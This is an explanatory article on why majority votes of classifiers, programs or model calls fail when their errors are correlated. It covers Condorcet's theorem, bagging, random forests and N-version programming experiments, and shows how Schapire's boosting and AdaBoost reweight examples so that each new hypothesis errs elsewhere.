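# Boosting, independent voting and the shared mistakes of an ensemble

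## When does a majority vote remove mistakes?

In machine learning, an ensemble is a set of prediction rules whose answers to the same question are combined into one, usually by a vote. When one member errs, the others may outvote it. Dietterich, in *Ensemble Methods in Machine Learning*, traces the approach back to Bayesian averaging and counts bagging and boosting among its later forms. Bagging trains each member on its own random resample of the data, while boosting trains members one after another, each on data reweighted towards the mistakes of the earlier ones. In both methods, a vote can correct a member's mistake only where most of the other members do not make the same mistake.

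### Terms

In a classification problem, each input has a label, which is its correct answer. An email's label, for example, is spam or not spam. A distribution gives the probability of each input. A hypothesis is a fixed rule that gives an answer to every input, and its error rate, ε, is the probability that it is wrong on an input drawn from a stated distribution. The distribution has to be stated because the same spam filter may err on 2% of office mail and 30% of another kind of mail.

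A weak learner is a procedure that takes labelled examples, each weighted by how much it counts, and returns a hypothesis that does somewhat better than chance on them. With two possible labels, chance means being wrong half the time, so a hypothesis's edge, γ, is one half minus its weighted error rate. A hypothesis with a weighted error rate of 30% has an edge of 0.2.

Two hypotheses make independent errors if, on a randomly drawn input, a mistake by one does not change the other's chance of a mistake. If each errs on 30% of inputs and their errors are independent, both err on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of inputs. Correlation measures how far the actual overlap departs from the overlap expected under independence. For two hypotheses with the same error rate ε, it equals (s − ε²) / (ε(1 − ε)), where s is the share of inputs on which both are wrong. The correlation is 1 when the mistakes fall on exactly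 the same inputs, 0 when they are independent, and negative when they coincide less often than independent mistakes would.

### Independent voters

Take three hypotheses with the same error rate, independent errors and a choice between two answers. The majority is wrong when at least two of them are wrong. The chance that one particular pair errs while the remaining voter is right is ε²(1 − ε), there are three such pairs, and all three voters err together with probability ε³. The error of the vote is therefore

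3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³.

If three independent voters each err with probability ε, their majority errs with probability 3ε² − 2ε³. At ε = 0.3 this is 0.27 − 0.054 = 0.216, so voting cuts the error from 30% to 21.6%. The reduction relative to a single voter is ε − 3ε² + 2ε³ = ε(1 − ε)(1 − 2ε). This is positive when 0 < ε < 1/2 and negative when 1/2 < ε < 1, so voting increases the error if the voters are usually wrong.

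Adding more voters reduces the error further. *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, by Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues, tabulates the accuracy of independent votes. For members with 30% error, its figures imply a vote error of 16.3% with five members, 12.6% with seven and 9.9% with nine. With 21 members, the vote fails only if 11 or more are wrong at once, which happens 2.6% of the time, according to *How voting helps*, a University of Washington lecture slide.

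The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the general result in 1785. In the modern form found in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), it has two conditions:

- Competence: every voter has the same probability p of being right, and p exceeds one half.
- Independence: whether one voter is right is independent of whether the others are.

Under these conditions the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) number of voters and tends to 1.

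If voters are independent and each is right with probability p above one half, the majority becomes more accurate as pairs of voters are added to an odd number. A new pair can correct a wrong majority only if the right side was one vote short and both new voters are right, and can overturn a right majority only if it led by one vote and both are wrong. Corrections and losses occur in the ratio p to 1 − p, so adding a pair helps exactly when p is above one half. The majority's accuracy then approaches 1 as voters are added, because the share of right votes settles at p by the law of large numbers.

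One condition is that all voters are equally competent. When they aren't, a plain majority can do worse than its best voter. For example, if three independent voters are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, their majority is right only 79.2% of the time. Weighting the votes fixes this. Berend and Kontorovich's *Consistency of weighted majority votes* starts from a rule by Nitzan and Paroush, which gives each independent voter a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the voter is right. The rule is optimal when the two answers are equally likely beforehand. In this example the weights are about 2.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so the strongest voter always decides.

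A majority vote may not help even when its classifiers are better than chance on average. Zhu (2013), in *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?*, considers a large collection of classifiers and two equally common classes. If each classifier recognises 45% of positive cases and raises a false alarm on 25% of negative ones, its error rate is 40%, which is better than guessing. But on average only 45% of the classifiers label a positive case correctly, so a large enough vote labels everything negative and is wrong on half of all cases. Zhu found that a plain vote helps only if the average classifier catches at least 50% of positives and raises false alarms on at most 50% of negatives. He was correcting a misreading of Schapire, who proved in 1990 that weak hypotheses can yield an arbitrarily accurate one. Schapire's construction builds the hypotheses in sequence, and it does not imply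 that a simple majority vote of any weak collection would be as accurate.

In Zhu's example, the classifiers' mistakes are independent within each class but not overall, which breaks Condorcet's condition. All the classifiers are less accurate on positives, so when one is wrong, the case is more likely to be positive and the others are more likely to be wrong too.

Berend and Kontorovich regard independence as the only truly restrictive assumption among the usual ones. Voters can fail to be independent even if they never communicate. Jurors who vote in secret have still heard the same witnesses, and if a witness lied convincingly, many of them will err together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that common causes create correlations, usually positive ones. Classifiers that learn from the same training data are in a similar position. In a rough calculation that Zhu himself calls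 speculative, if the correlation between every two members of an ensemble is 0.7, even an unlimited number of voters improves on the typical member by little more than four percentage points at best.

### Ten questions, three voters

Suppose three voters, A, B and C, answer the same ten yes/no questions, and each gets exactly three wrong. To show the effect of shared mistakes, we vary which questions each voter gets wrong while keeping every voter's error rate at 30%. Because each question has only two possible answers, any two voters who are wrong on the same question give the same wrong answer and form a majority. A cross marks a wrong answer.

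**Identical mistakes**

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| B | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| C | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Vote | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

The vote is wrong on 30%. Voters B and C add nothing, and a thousand more like them would add nothing either.

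**Independent mistakes (one possible draw)**

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| B | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| C | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Vote | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

Here each voter makes three mistakes, placed at random. The vote misses two questions in this draw and 2.16 on average, which matches the formula's 21.6%. If A's mistakes stay fixed, there are 14,400 equally likely ways to place B's and C's. The vote misses exactly two questions in 49% of them, and three or four in about 33%, where it does no better than a single voter.

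**Disjoint mistakes**

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| C | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Vote | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

On each question, at most one voter is wrong, so the majority vote is always right. When the mistakes are placed at random, this happens in only 140 of the 14,400 cases, about 1%.

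**Mistakes in overlapping pairs**

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| B | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| C | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Vote | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

The vote is now wrong on 40% of the questions, more than any of its members. The members make nine mistakes in all, and two on the same question are enough to make the vote wrong, so the vote can lose at most four questions. Identical mistakes do less harm than the overlapping pairs because three mistakes fall on each lost question, one more than necessary.

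Kuncheva and colleagues went through the possible arrangements of right and wrong answers for three classifiers that are each right on seven of ten objects, and found that the accuracy of the vote ranged from 60% to 100%. For classifiers right on six of ten, they list all 28 distinct arrangements. The vote beats the 64.8% that independent classifiers would reach in 12 of these, equals a single classifier in 11, and does worse than a single classifier in 5. These are counts of possible arrangements, and as Kuncheva and colleagues point out, nobody knows which ones are likely to occur in a real problem.

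The members' error rates therefore do not determine the error rate of the vote. Three voters with 30% error each can produce a vote with 0% error or 40%, and testing them one at a time cannot show which. A larger committee is also not always better. With the overlapping pairs, one voter picked at random is wrong on 30% of the questions and the majority vote of all three is wrong on 40%, so the best number of voters is one. Bax (2021), in *Selecting a number of voters for a voting ensemble*, proved more generally that any number of voters may be the best one, depending on how often one, two, three or more members are wrong on the same input.

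### Decorrelated and complementary errors

For three voters, the error rate of the majority vote equals the sum of the shares of questions that each pair gets wrong together, minus twice the share that all three get wrong. The subtraction is needed because the sum counts those questions three times. If the voters err independently, each at rate ε, the error rate of the vote is 3ε² − 2ε³.

| Arrangement | Sum of the three pairs' shared mistakes | All three wrong | Vote wrong | Average correlation of a pair |
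|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 90% | 30% | 30% | 1 |
| Independent (average) | 27% | 2.7% | 21.6% | 0 |
| Disjoint | 0% | 0% | 0% | −0.43 |
| Overlapping pairs | 40% | 0% | 40% | 0.21 |

Errors are decorrelated if they coincide no more often than independent errors with the same rates would. In the example, that means any two voters are both wrong on at most 9% of the questions. Errors are complementary if they coincide less often than independent errors would. The disjoint mistakes are as complementary as possible because they never coincide, while the identical and overlapping mistakes coincide too often to be decorrelated.

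Decorrelating the voters' mistakes guarantees some improvement here, but less than independence does. If every pair shares mistakes on at most 9% of questions, the vote errs on at most 27%, which is better than a single voter's 30%. The vote can still do worse than the 21.6% error of independent voters. When every pair shares exactly 9% and all three voters are never wrong on the same question, the error is 27%. Pairwise correlation is also a poor guide to which of two ensembles votes better. Identical mistakes have a correlation of 1 and overlapping pairs only 0.21, yet the overlapping pairs produce the worse vote. Kuncheva and colleagues found the same problem with another measure of pairwise dependence. On average it was lower in the arrangements that beat independence, but the values in both groups were scattered across the whole range.

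A majority vote of three voters, each with 30% error, can reach zero error only if their errors are complementary. Kuncheva, Whitaker and Shipp (2003), in *Limits on the majority vote accuracy in classifier fusion*, found the largest gains where all pairs have the same negative dependence, as they do in the disjoint table. However, Ruta and Gabrys (2002), in *A theoretical analysis of the limits of majority voting errors*, consider negatively correlated classifiers very unlikely in real classification problems and their benefits usually unattainable.

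Useful disagreement can come from independent randomness or from refocusing. Random forests use independent randomness: they train many decision trees on random samples of the data and, in the words of *Neural Network Ensembles* (2021), achieve diversity only "by happenstance". Refocusing means choosing the next member based on where the earlier ones failed, as boosting does by giving more weight to the examples they got wrong. In AI safety, the question arose as "reliability amplification", the problem of combining several calls to a system that sometimes fails to make a system that fails far less often.

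## Why do independently made copies still fail together?

Bagging is the plainest way to build an ensemble on independent randomness. Breiman (1996), in *Bagging Predictors*, introduced it under the full name "bootstrap aggregating". It has four steps:

1. Draw N examples at random from a training set of N labelled examples, putting each one back before the next draw.
2. Train a hypothesis on this resample.
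3. Repeat both steps many times, with fresh draws each time.
4. Answer each new input by a vote of all the hypotheses.

A single draw misses a given example with probability 1 − 1/N, so all N draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, which is close to 1/e, or 0.37, unless N is small. Each resample contains about 63% of the distinct examples, some several times. Every member learns from a slightly different data set, and no member's training depends on another member's errors.

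Breiman tried bagging on decision trees, which classify an input through a sequence of questions about its features, and on the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives an input the label of the most similar training example. The error rates below are averages over 100 runs.

| Data set | One tree | 50 bagged trees | One nearest-neighbour rule | 100 bagged nearest-neighbour rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
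| Waveform (simulated) | 29.1% | 19.3% | 26.1% | 26.1% |
| Heart | 4.9% | 2.8% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 3.7% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Ionosphere | 11.2% | 7.9% | 36.5% | 36.5% |
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 23.9% | 29.3% | 29.3% |
| Glass | 30.4% | 23.6% | 30.1% | 30.1% |

Breiman explains the contrast by stability. Decision trees are unstable because changing a few training examples can change the question at the top of a tree, and with it everything below. The nearest-neighbour rule is stable. Each resample has a 63% chance of containing the training example nearest to a given input, and when it does, the member trained on it gives the same answer as a rule trained on all the data. The vote can differ from that answer only if the nearest example is missing from at least half the resamples, and with 100 resamples the chance of that is under 1%.

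Instability alone does not make voting useful, as Breiman illustrates with a calculation for a single input. Suppose the input belongs to class 1 with probability 0.9, and 60% of the hypotheses that the training procedure might produce answer "class 1". One hypothesis is then right with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. A large vote always answers "class 1" and is right with probability 0.9. If only 40% answered "class 1", a single hypothesis would be right with probability 0.42 and a large vote with probability 0.1. Breiman therefore warns that voting can make poor classifiers worse, because a large vote gives the most common answer even when that answer is usually wrong.

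### The limit on averaging

On the waveform data, the error fell from 29.1% to 21.8% with ten resamples, 19.4% with 25 and 19.3% with 50. With 100 it was still 19.3%, although the lowest error any rule could reach on these data is 14%.

The variance of an average has a similar floor. Suppose B members each make a numerical prediction with variance σ², and the predictions of any two members have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum consists of B variances of σ² and B(B − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by B² gives

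variance of the average = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/B.

Adding members shrinks only the term (1 − ρ)σ²/B. If σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.3, the variance is 0.37 with ten members and 0.307 with a hundred, and it never falls below 0.3. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies the formula to repeated calls to one language model and restates it as an effective number of independent members, B/(1 + (B − 1)ρ). This number cannot exceed 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.3 even an unlimited ensemble is equivalent to only 3.3 independent members. The result is exact for averages but only a rough guide to votes.

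Bagged members are correlated because all their resamples come from one training set, and a quirk of that set turns up in most of the resamples. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, reduced the correlation by adding more randomness. In the forests he tested, each tree learns from its own resample, and each split in the tree can use only a small random selection of the input variables.

He also derived a bound on a forest's error from two quantities. The strength, s, is the share of trees that give the right answer minus the share that give the most popular wrong answer, averaged over inputs. With two classes it equals 1 − 2ε, where ε is the average error rate of a tree. The correlation, ρ̄, is the average correlation between two trees, which with two classes is the correlation between their being right. For a large forest with positive strength,

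error of the forest ≤ ρ̄(1 − s²)/s².

The proof uses the margin, which is the lead of the right answer over its strongest rival on a given input. The forest errs only where the margin is below zero, which is at least s below its average. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of this is at most the variance of the margin divided by s². That variance equals the average covariance between two independently drawn trees, which is at most ρ̄(1 − s²).

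If each tree errs on 30% of inputs, then s = 0.4 and the bound is 5.25ρ̄. A correlation of 0.02 guarantees an error of at most 10.5%, but a correlation of 0.2 guarantees nothing, since the bound exceeds 100%. Breiman considered the bound likely to be loose and used it mainly as a guide to the trade-off between strength and correlation. He measured that trade-off on an artificial problem with ten classes and 1,000 input variables, each carrying very little information:

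| Variables available at each branching | Average error of one tree | Strength | Correlation | Error of the forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.069 | 0.012 | 10.7% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.22 | 0.045 | 3.0% |
| 25 | 60% | 0.28 | 0.065 | 2.8% |

Guessing would be wrong 90% of the time here, so the trees in the top row are barely better than chance. Their forest is still wrong on only 10.7% of inputs because the trees are almost uncorrelated, so each further tree can add a little accuracy. Giving the trees more variables made them stronger and more alike, and on this problem the added strength mattered more. On a set of sonar readings, by contrast, the trees stopped getting stronger beyond about four variables while the correlation between them kept growing, and the forest's error was lowest with roughly four to eight variables.

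### Difficulty that all copies share

Ensemble members can make correlated mistakes even if they share no training data. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed this for N-version programming in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. In N-version programming, several programmers work from one specification without contact with each other, and a computer runs all their versions and takes the majority output. Engineers had hoped that versions written independently would also fail independently.

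In the model, each input x has a failure probability θ(x), the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on x. Two programmers drawn at random, independently of each other, write programs that both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over the inputs that occur in use, the probability of a joint failure is

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

If two copies failed independently, the probability that both fail would be only E[θ]². The excess, Var(θ), measures how unevenly difficulty is spread over the inputs. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two similar coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25. The coins are correlated for the same reason as the classifiers in Zhu's example, which were all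 less accurate on positive cases.

The versions fail independently only if θ, the proportion of versions that fail on a given input, is the same for practically every input. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications. Voting can fall far short of what independence predicts even when failures are rare. In one hypothetical population, all programmers handle the same 98.98% of inputs correctly, and between 1% and 10% of them err on each of the others. A single version then fails on 0.02% of inputs on average. Voting among five versions cuts this about a hundredfold, but the independence formula predicts more than a hundred-thousandfold. Pushing the failure probability below one in a billion takes 17 versions, instead of the five that would be enough if failures were independent.

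The same reasoning applies to bagging. Once the training set is fixed, the resamples are independent draws, and θ(x) is the share of resamples whose tree is wrong on x. The trees make correlated mistakes because some inputs are hard for most trees that this training set can produce.

### Why independent copies cannot have complementary errors

Members are independent copies if the same random process produces each of them without information about the others. Let θ be the probability that such a copy errs on a given input. The covariance between the errors of two independent copies is then E[θ²] − E[θ]² = Var(θ), which cannot be negative. Their mistakes therefore coincide, on average over draws, at least as often as independent mistakes would.

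The argument requires few assumptions about how the copies are made. A sequence of outcomes is exchangeable if shuffling it leaves all its probabilities unchanged, as when nothing distinguishes one call to a system from another. Bruno de Finetti proved that any exchangeable sequence of right and wrong outcomes that could continue without end has the same probabilities as a sequence generated by drawing a failure rate θ at random, then letting each attempt fail independently with probability θ. Bay and Yearick use this theorem to show that such attempts can never be negatively correlated.

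The condition "without end" matters because a small committee can be exchangeable and still have complementary errors. The three voters with disjoint mistakes had a correlation of −0.43, even though swapping their names changes nothing. But the variance of an average cannot be negative, so the averaging formula implies that ρ is at least −1/(B − 1). This lower limit is −0.5 for three members, −0.01 for 101, and zero for a process that can always supply another copy.

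The result concerns averages over draws, so a particular pair may do better. Eckhardt and Lee point out that two versions may happen to fail on entirely separate inputs. But anyone who wants to pick such a pair has to look at where each version fails, and is then no longer choosing blindly.

### Easy inputs and hard inputs

Suppose a copy's probability of error, θ, is 0.05 on 80% of inputs and 0.8 on the remaining 20%. One copy errs on 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 20% of inputs. Two copies err together on 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 13%, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors is 0.56. When one copy errs, another has a 65% chance of erring on the same input.

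| Copies voting | Error on easy inputs | Error on hard inputs | Error overall | Error if all mistakes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 89.6% | 18.5% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 94.2% | 18.9% | 5.8% |
| 7 | 0.02% | 96.7% | 19.3% | 3.3% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 100% | 20% | 0% |

Going from one copy to three removes most of the mistakes on easy inputs, which by itself would lower the overall error by 3.4 percentage points. It also adds mistakes on hard inputs, where most copies are wrong, and this raises the error by 1.9 points. Further copies remove almost no more mistakes on easy inputs but keep adding them on hard ones, so three copies are the best choice here and an unlimited number do no better than one.

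Eckhardt and Lee show that, as voters are added, the error of the vote approaches the share of inputs on which θ exceeds one half, plus half the share on which θ equals one half. If θ never exceeds one half, a vote is on average at least as good as a single version. An average failure rate below one half does not guarantee this, because voting may add more errors on the inputs where θ exceeds one half than it removes on the others.

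### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how θ varies in practice. Knight and Leveson tested independence directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine to write a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment.

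Nine programs came from Virginia and 18 from Irvine. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on one million random cases and compared each program's 241 results per case with those of a heavily tested reference program. Any discrepancy or crash counted as a failure.

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the failures had been independent, the programs' separate failure rates would have produced about 126 such cases. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

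Contact between the students is an unlikely explanation, since programs from different universities also failed together. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, they would have failed together on fewer than one case on average.

Some of the shared failures came from the same misconception. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision of the comparison they had to use. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and the students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had been hardest. Both findings fit a model in which difficulty is a property of the problem. Another explanation Knight and Leveson consider is that debugging and testing may remove unusual faults more readily than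 common ones.

Knight and Leveson had expected objections to their use of students, and replied that the program by their most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. They also acknowledged that the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and that the result might not extend to other applications. But they advised waiting for more evidence before relying on N-version programming where failure could endanger lives. Some proponents of the method attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it.

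According to the published counts, majority voting would still have made failures much rarer, even though the programs did not fail independently. A program picked at random fails on about 702 of the million cases. In a random group of three, two or more fail together on about 37 cases, so a majority vote is roughly 19 times as reliable as a single program. If failures were independent, there would be about one such case, and the vote would be more than 600 times as reliable. Since no more than eight programs ever failed together, a vote of all 27 would have been right every time.

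Littlewood and Rushby (2010), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call the wholly negative reading of such experiments "somewhat unfair". They note that Airbus flight control systems with diverse software had been used very extensively, apparently without a critical failure. But engineers cannot multiply two failure probabilities of one in a thousand and claim one in a million. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates such systems require. The question is topical again because language models have made extra versions of a program cheap to produce, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports.

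### Deliberately different methods

The proof that errors cannot be complementary requires every member to come from the same process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that requirement and let programmers use different development methods. An input may then be hard under method A and easy under method B, so each method has its own failure probabilities, θA and θB. If one programmer uses each method, the probability that both versions fail is

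E[θA θB] = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

With a single method, the covariance reduces to Var(θ), which cannot be negative. Two methods can give a negative covariance, and the versions then fail together less often than independent versions would.

To extend the earlier example, suppose three methods each have θ = 0.8 on a fifth of the inputs and 0.05 on the rest, with a different fifth for each method. Every version still errs on 20% of inputs. Two versions by different methods fail together on 1.75% of inputs, compared with 13% for two versions by the same method. A vote of three versions, one by each method, errs on 5.0% of inputs, compared with 18.5% for three versions by the same method and 10.4% for three versions with independent mistakes.

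The gain depends on assigning one version to each method. If each programmer picked a method at random, the versions would again be independent copies of a single process, and the vote of three would err about 13% of the time. Littlewood and Miller found an optimal way to allocate methods for certain systems that work as long as at least one version works. For majority votes of three, every simple rule they found relied on conditions that nobody can verify in practice.

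Nuclear engineers apply the same idea when they base separate reactor protection channels on temperature, pressure and flow rate. But different methods do not guarantee a negative covariance, because some inputs may be hard for all of them. Littlewood and Rushby expect even channels of different design to generally have positively dependent failures.

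## How does boosting make the next hypothesis err elsewhere?

In boosting, the designer sees the failures of the earlier hypotheses before training the next one, whereas engineers who assign a different method to each version have to choose the methods before seeing any failures.

Boosting began as a theoretical question in 1988, when the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether every problem that has a weak learner also has a strong one, meaning an efficient procedure whose hypotheses can be as accurate as the user wants. Schapire proved that it does in *The Strength of Weak Learnability* (1990). He reports that Kearns had already argued convincingly against the natural approach of running the weak learner many times and taking a majority vote. One difficulty is that a weak learner may return the same hypothesis every time it receives examples from the same distribution,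 in which case voting doesn't improve accuracy. Schapire therefore changes the distribution between runs.

### Three hypotheses from three distributions

Suppose a learner receives labelled examples from any distribution and returns a hypothesis that errs on a share ε of that distribution, where ε is below one half. Schapire runs it three times:

1. The learner trains h₁ on the original distribution.
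2. It trains h₂ on a distribution where h₁ is right exactly half the time. To produce each example, toss a fair coin. On heads, draw from the original distribution until an input comes up that h₁ gets right. On tails, draw until one comes up that h₁ gets wrong.
3. It trains h₃ only on inputs where h₁ and h₂ disagree. Draw from the original distribution and discard every input on which they agree.

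If h₁ and h₂ agree on a new input, the combined hypothesis gives their answer. Otherwise it gives h₃'s answer. With two possible answers, this is a majority vote.

On its own distribution, h₁ does better than guessing, but the coin toss in step 2 removes that advantage. A hypothesis that beats chance on the new distribution must therefore contain information that h₁ lacks. Step 3 leaves out the inputs on which h₁ and h₂ agree because h₃ cannot change the result there.

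To find the error of the vote, let r be the share of original inputs on which h₁ and h₂ both err. Step 2 changes the total probability of h₁'s mistakes from ε to one half, so it multiplies the probability of each of these inputs by 1/(2ε). By the same reasoning, it multiplies the probability of each input that h₁ gets right by 1/(2(1 − ε)). On the new distribution, both hypotheses then err on a share r/(2ε). Since h₂ errs on ε in total, it errs alone on ε − r/(2ε). Converted back to the original distribution, this is

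only h₂ wrong = 2(1 − ε)(ε − r/(2ε)) = 2ε(1 − ε) − r(1 − ε)/ε.

The share on which only h₁ is wrong is ε − r. Adding the two shares gives

h₁ and h₂ disagree = 3ε − 2ε² − r/ε.

The vote is wrong wherever h₁ and h₂ are both wrong, and also on a share ε of their disagreements, where h₃ errs. Its error is therefore

r + ε(3ε − 2ε² − r/ε) = r + 3ε² − 2ε³ − r = 3ε² − 2ε³.

An overlap of r between the mistakes of h₁ and h₂ adds r to the error of the vote, but it also leaves fewer disagreements for h₃ to decide, which reduces h₃'s mistakes on them by exactly r. The two effects cancel, so the vote has the same error as a vote of three independent voters.

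For ε = 0.3, r can lie anywhere between 0 and 18%:

| h₁ and h₂ both wrong | h₂'s error on the original inputs | Correlation between the errors of h₁ and h₂ | h₁ and h₂ disagree | Mistakes added by h₃ | Vote wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42% | −0.56 | 72% | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| 9% | 30% | 0 | 42% | 12.6% | 21.6% |
| 18% | 18% | 0.72 | 12% | 3.6% | 21.6% |

So h₂ may err on 42% of the original inputs or on only 18%, and the vote errs on 21.6% either way. The construction does not make the errors independent, or even uncorrelated. In the 18% case, every mistake by h₂ is also a mistake by h₁. The vote still does as well as independent voters because h₃ trains on exactly the inputs where h₁ and h₂ disagree and its answer decides the vote.

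In that case h₂ alone would be better than the vote. Schapire's algorithm therefore estimates h₂'s error on the original distribution and returns h₂ by itself if that error is already low enough. Schapire also shows that the vote's error is at most 3ε² − 2ε³ if each hypothesis has error at most ε on its own distribution.

The three-way vote can then serve as the learner in a larger three-way vote. Starting from an error of 30%, nesting reduces the error to 21.6% with three hypotheses, 12.0% with nine, 4.0% with 27 and 0.5% with 81. A single vote of nine independent voters would do slightly better than the nested vote of nine, with an error of 9.9%. A learner that is right on only 51% of inputs improves much more slowly, needing 12 levels of nesting and up to 3¹² = 531,441 hypotheses to reach 99.9% accuracy.

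### AdaBoost

Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, replaced the nested votes with a single weighted vote. Their algorithm, AdaBoost, works on a fixed set of m labelled examples. Each example has a weight, the weights add up to 1, and at the start they all equal 1/m. Round t has four steps:

1. Give the weighted examples to the weak learner, which returns a hypothesis hₜ. (A learner that cannot handle weights can train on a random sample drawn in proportion to them.)
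2. Add up the weights of the examples that hₜ gets wrong. The sum is its weighted error rate, εₜ.
3. Give hₜ the vote weight aₜ = ½ ln((1 − εₜ)/εₜ).
4. Multiply the weight of every example that hₜ gets wrong by e^(aₜ), and the weight of every example it gets right by e^(−aₜ). Then divide all the weights by their sum, Zₜ, so that they add up to 1 again.

After T rounds, AdaBoost classifies a new input by a weighted vote of the T hypotheses. A hypothesis with a weighted error of 10% has a vote weight of 1.10, one with 30% has 0.42, and one with 50% has 0.

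Step 4 always leaves the latest hypothesis with a weighted error of exactly one half. To see why, note that e^(aₜ) = √((1 − εₜ)/εₜ). Before the division, the examples that hₜ gets wrong have a total weight of

εₜ × √((1 − εₜ)/εₜ) = √(εₜ(1 − εₜ)),

and the examples it gets right have a total weight of

(1 − εₜ) × √(εₜ/(1 − εₜ)) = √(εₜ(1 − εₜ)).

The totals are equal, so after the division each is one half. Their sum also gives Zₜ = 2√(εₜ(1 − εₜ)).

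Together, the multiplication and the division scale the weight of each misclassified example by 1/(2εₜ) and that of each correctly classified example by 1/(2(1 − εₜ)). Schapire's coin toss changes the probabilities by the same factors, so AdaBoost repeats his second step after every round, on a fixed set of examples.

### Three rounds on ten examples

Suppose the ten questions from the first example are now training examples, each with a weight of 0.1. Voter A is the first hypothesis and is wrong on questions 1, 2 and 3, so its weighted error is 0.3 and its vote weight is ½ ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.42. The update raises the weight of each mistake from 0.1 to 0.1/0.6 = 1/6 and lowers the weight of each of the other seven questions to 0.1/1.4 = 1/14. The three mistakes now have a total weight of 1/2, and so do the seven right answers.

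The earlier tables contained four versions of voter B, each with three mistakes. Under equal weights a learner has no reason to prefer any of them, but under the new weights they differ:

| B is wrong on | Mistakes shared with A | Error under equal weights | Error under the new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 30% | 50% |
| 1, 2, 4 | 2 | 30% | 40.5% |
| 3, 6, 8 | 1 | 30% | 31.0% |
| 4, 5, 6 | 0 | 30% | 21.4% |

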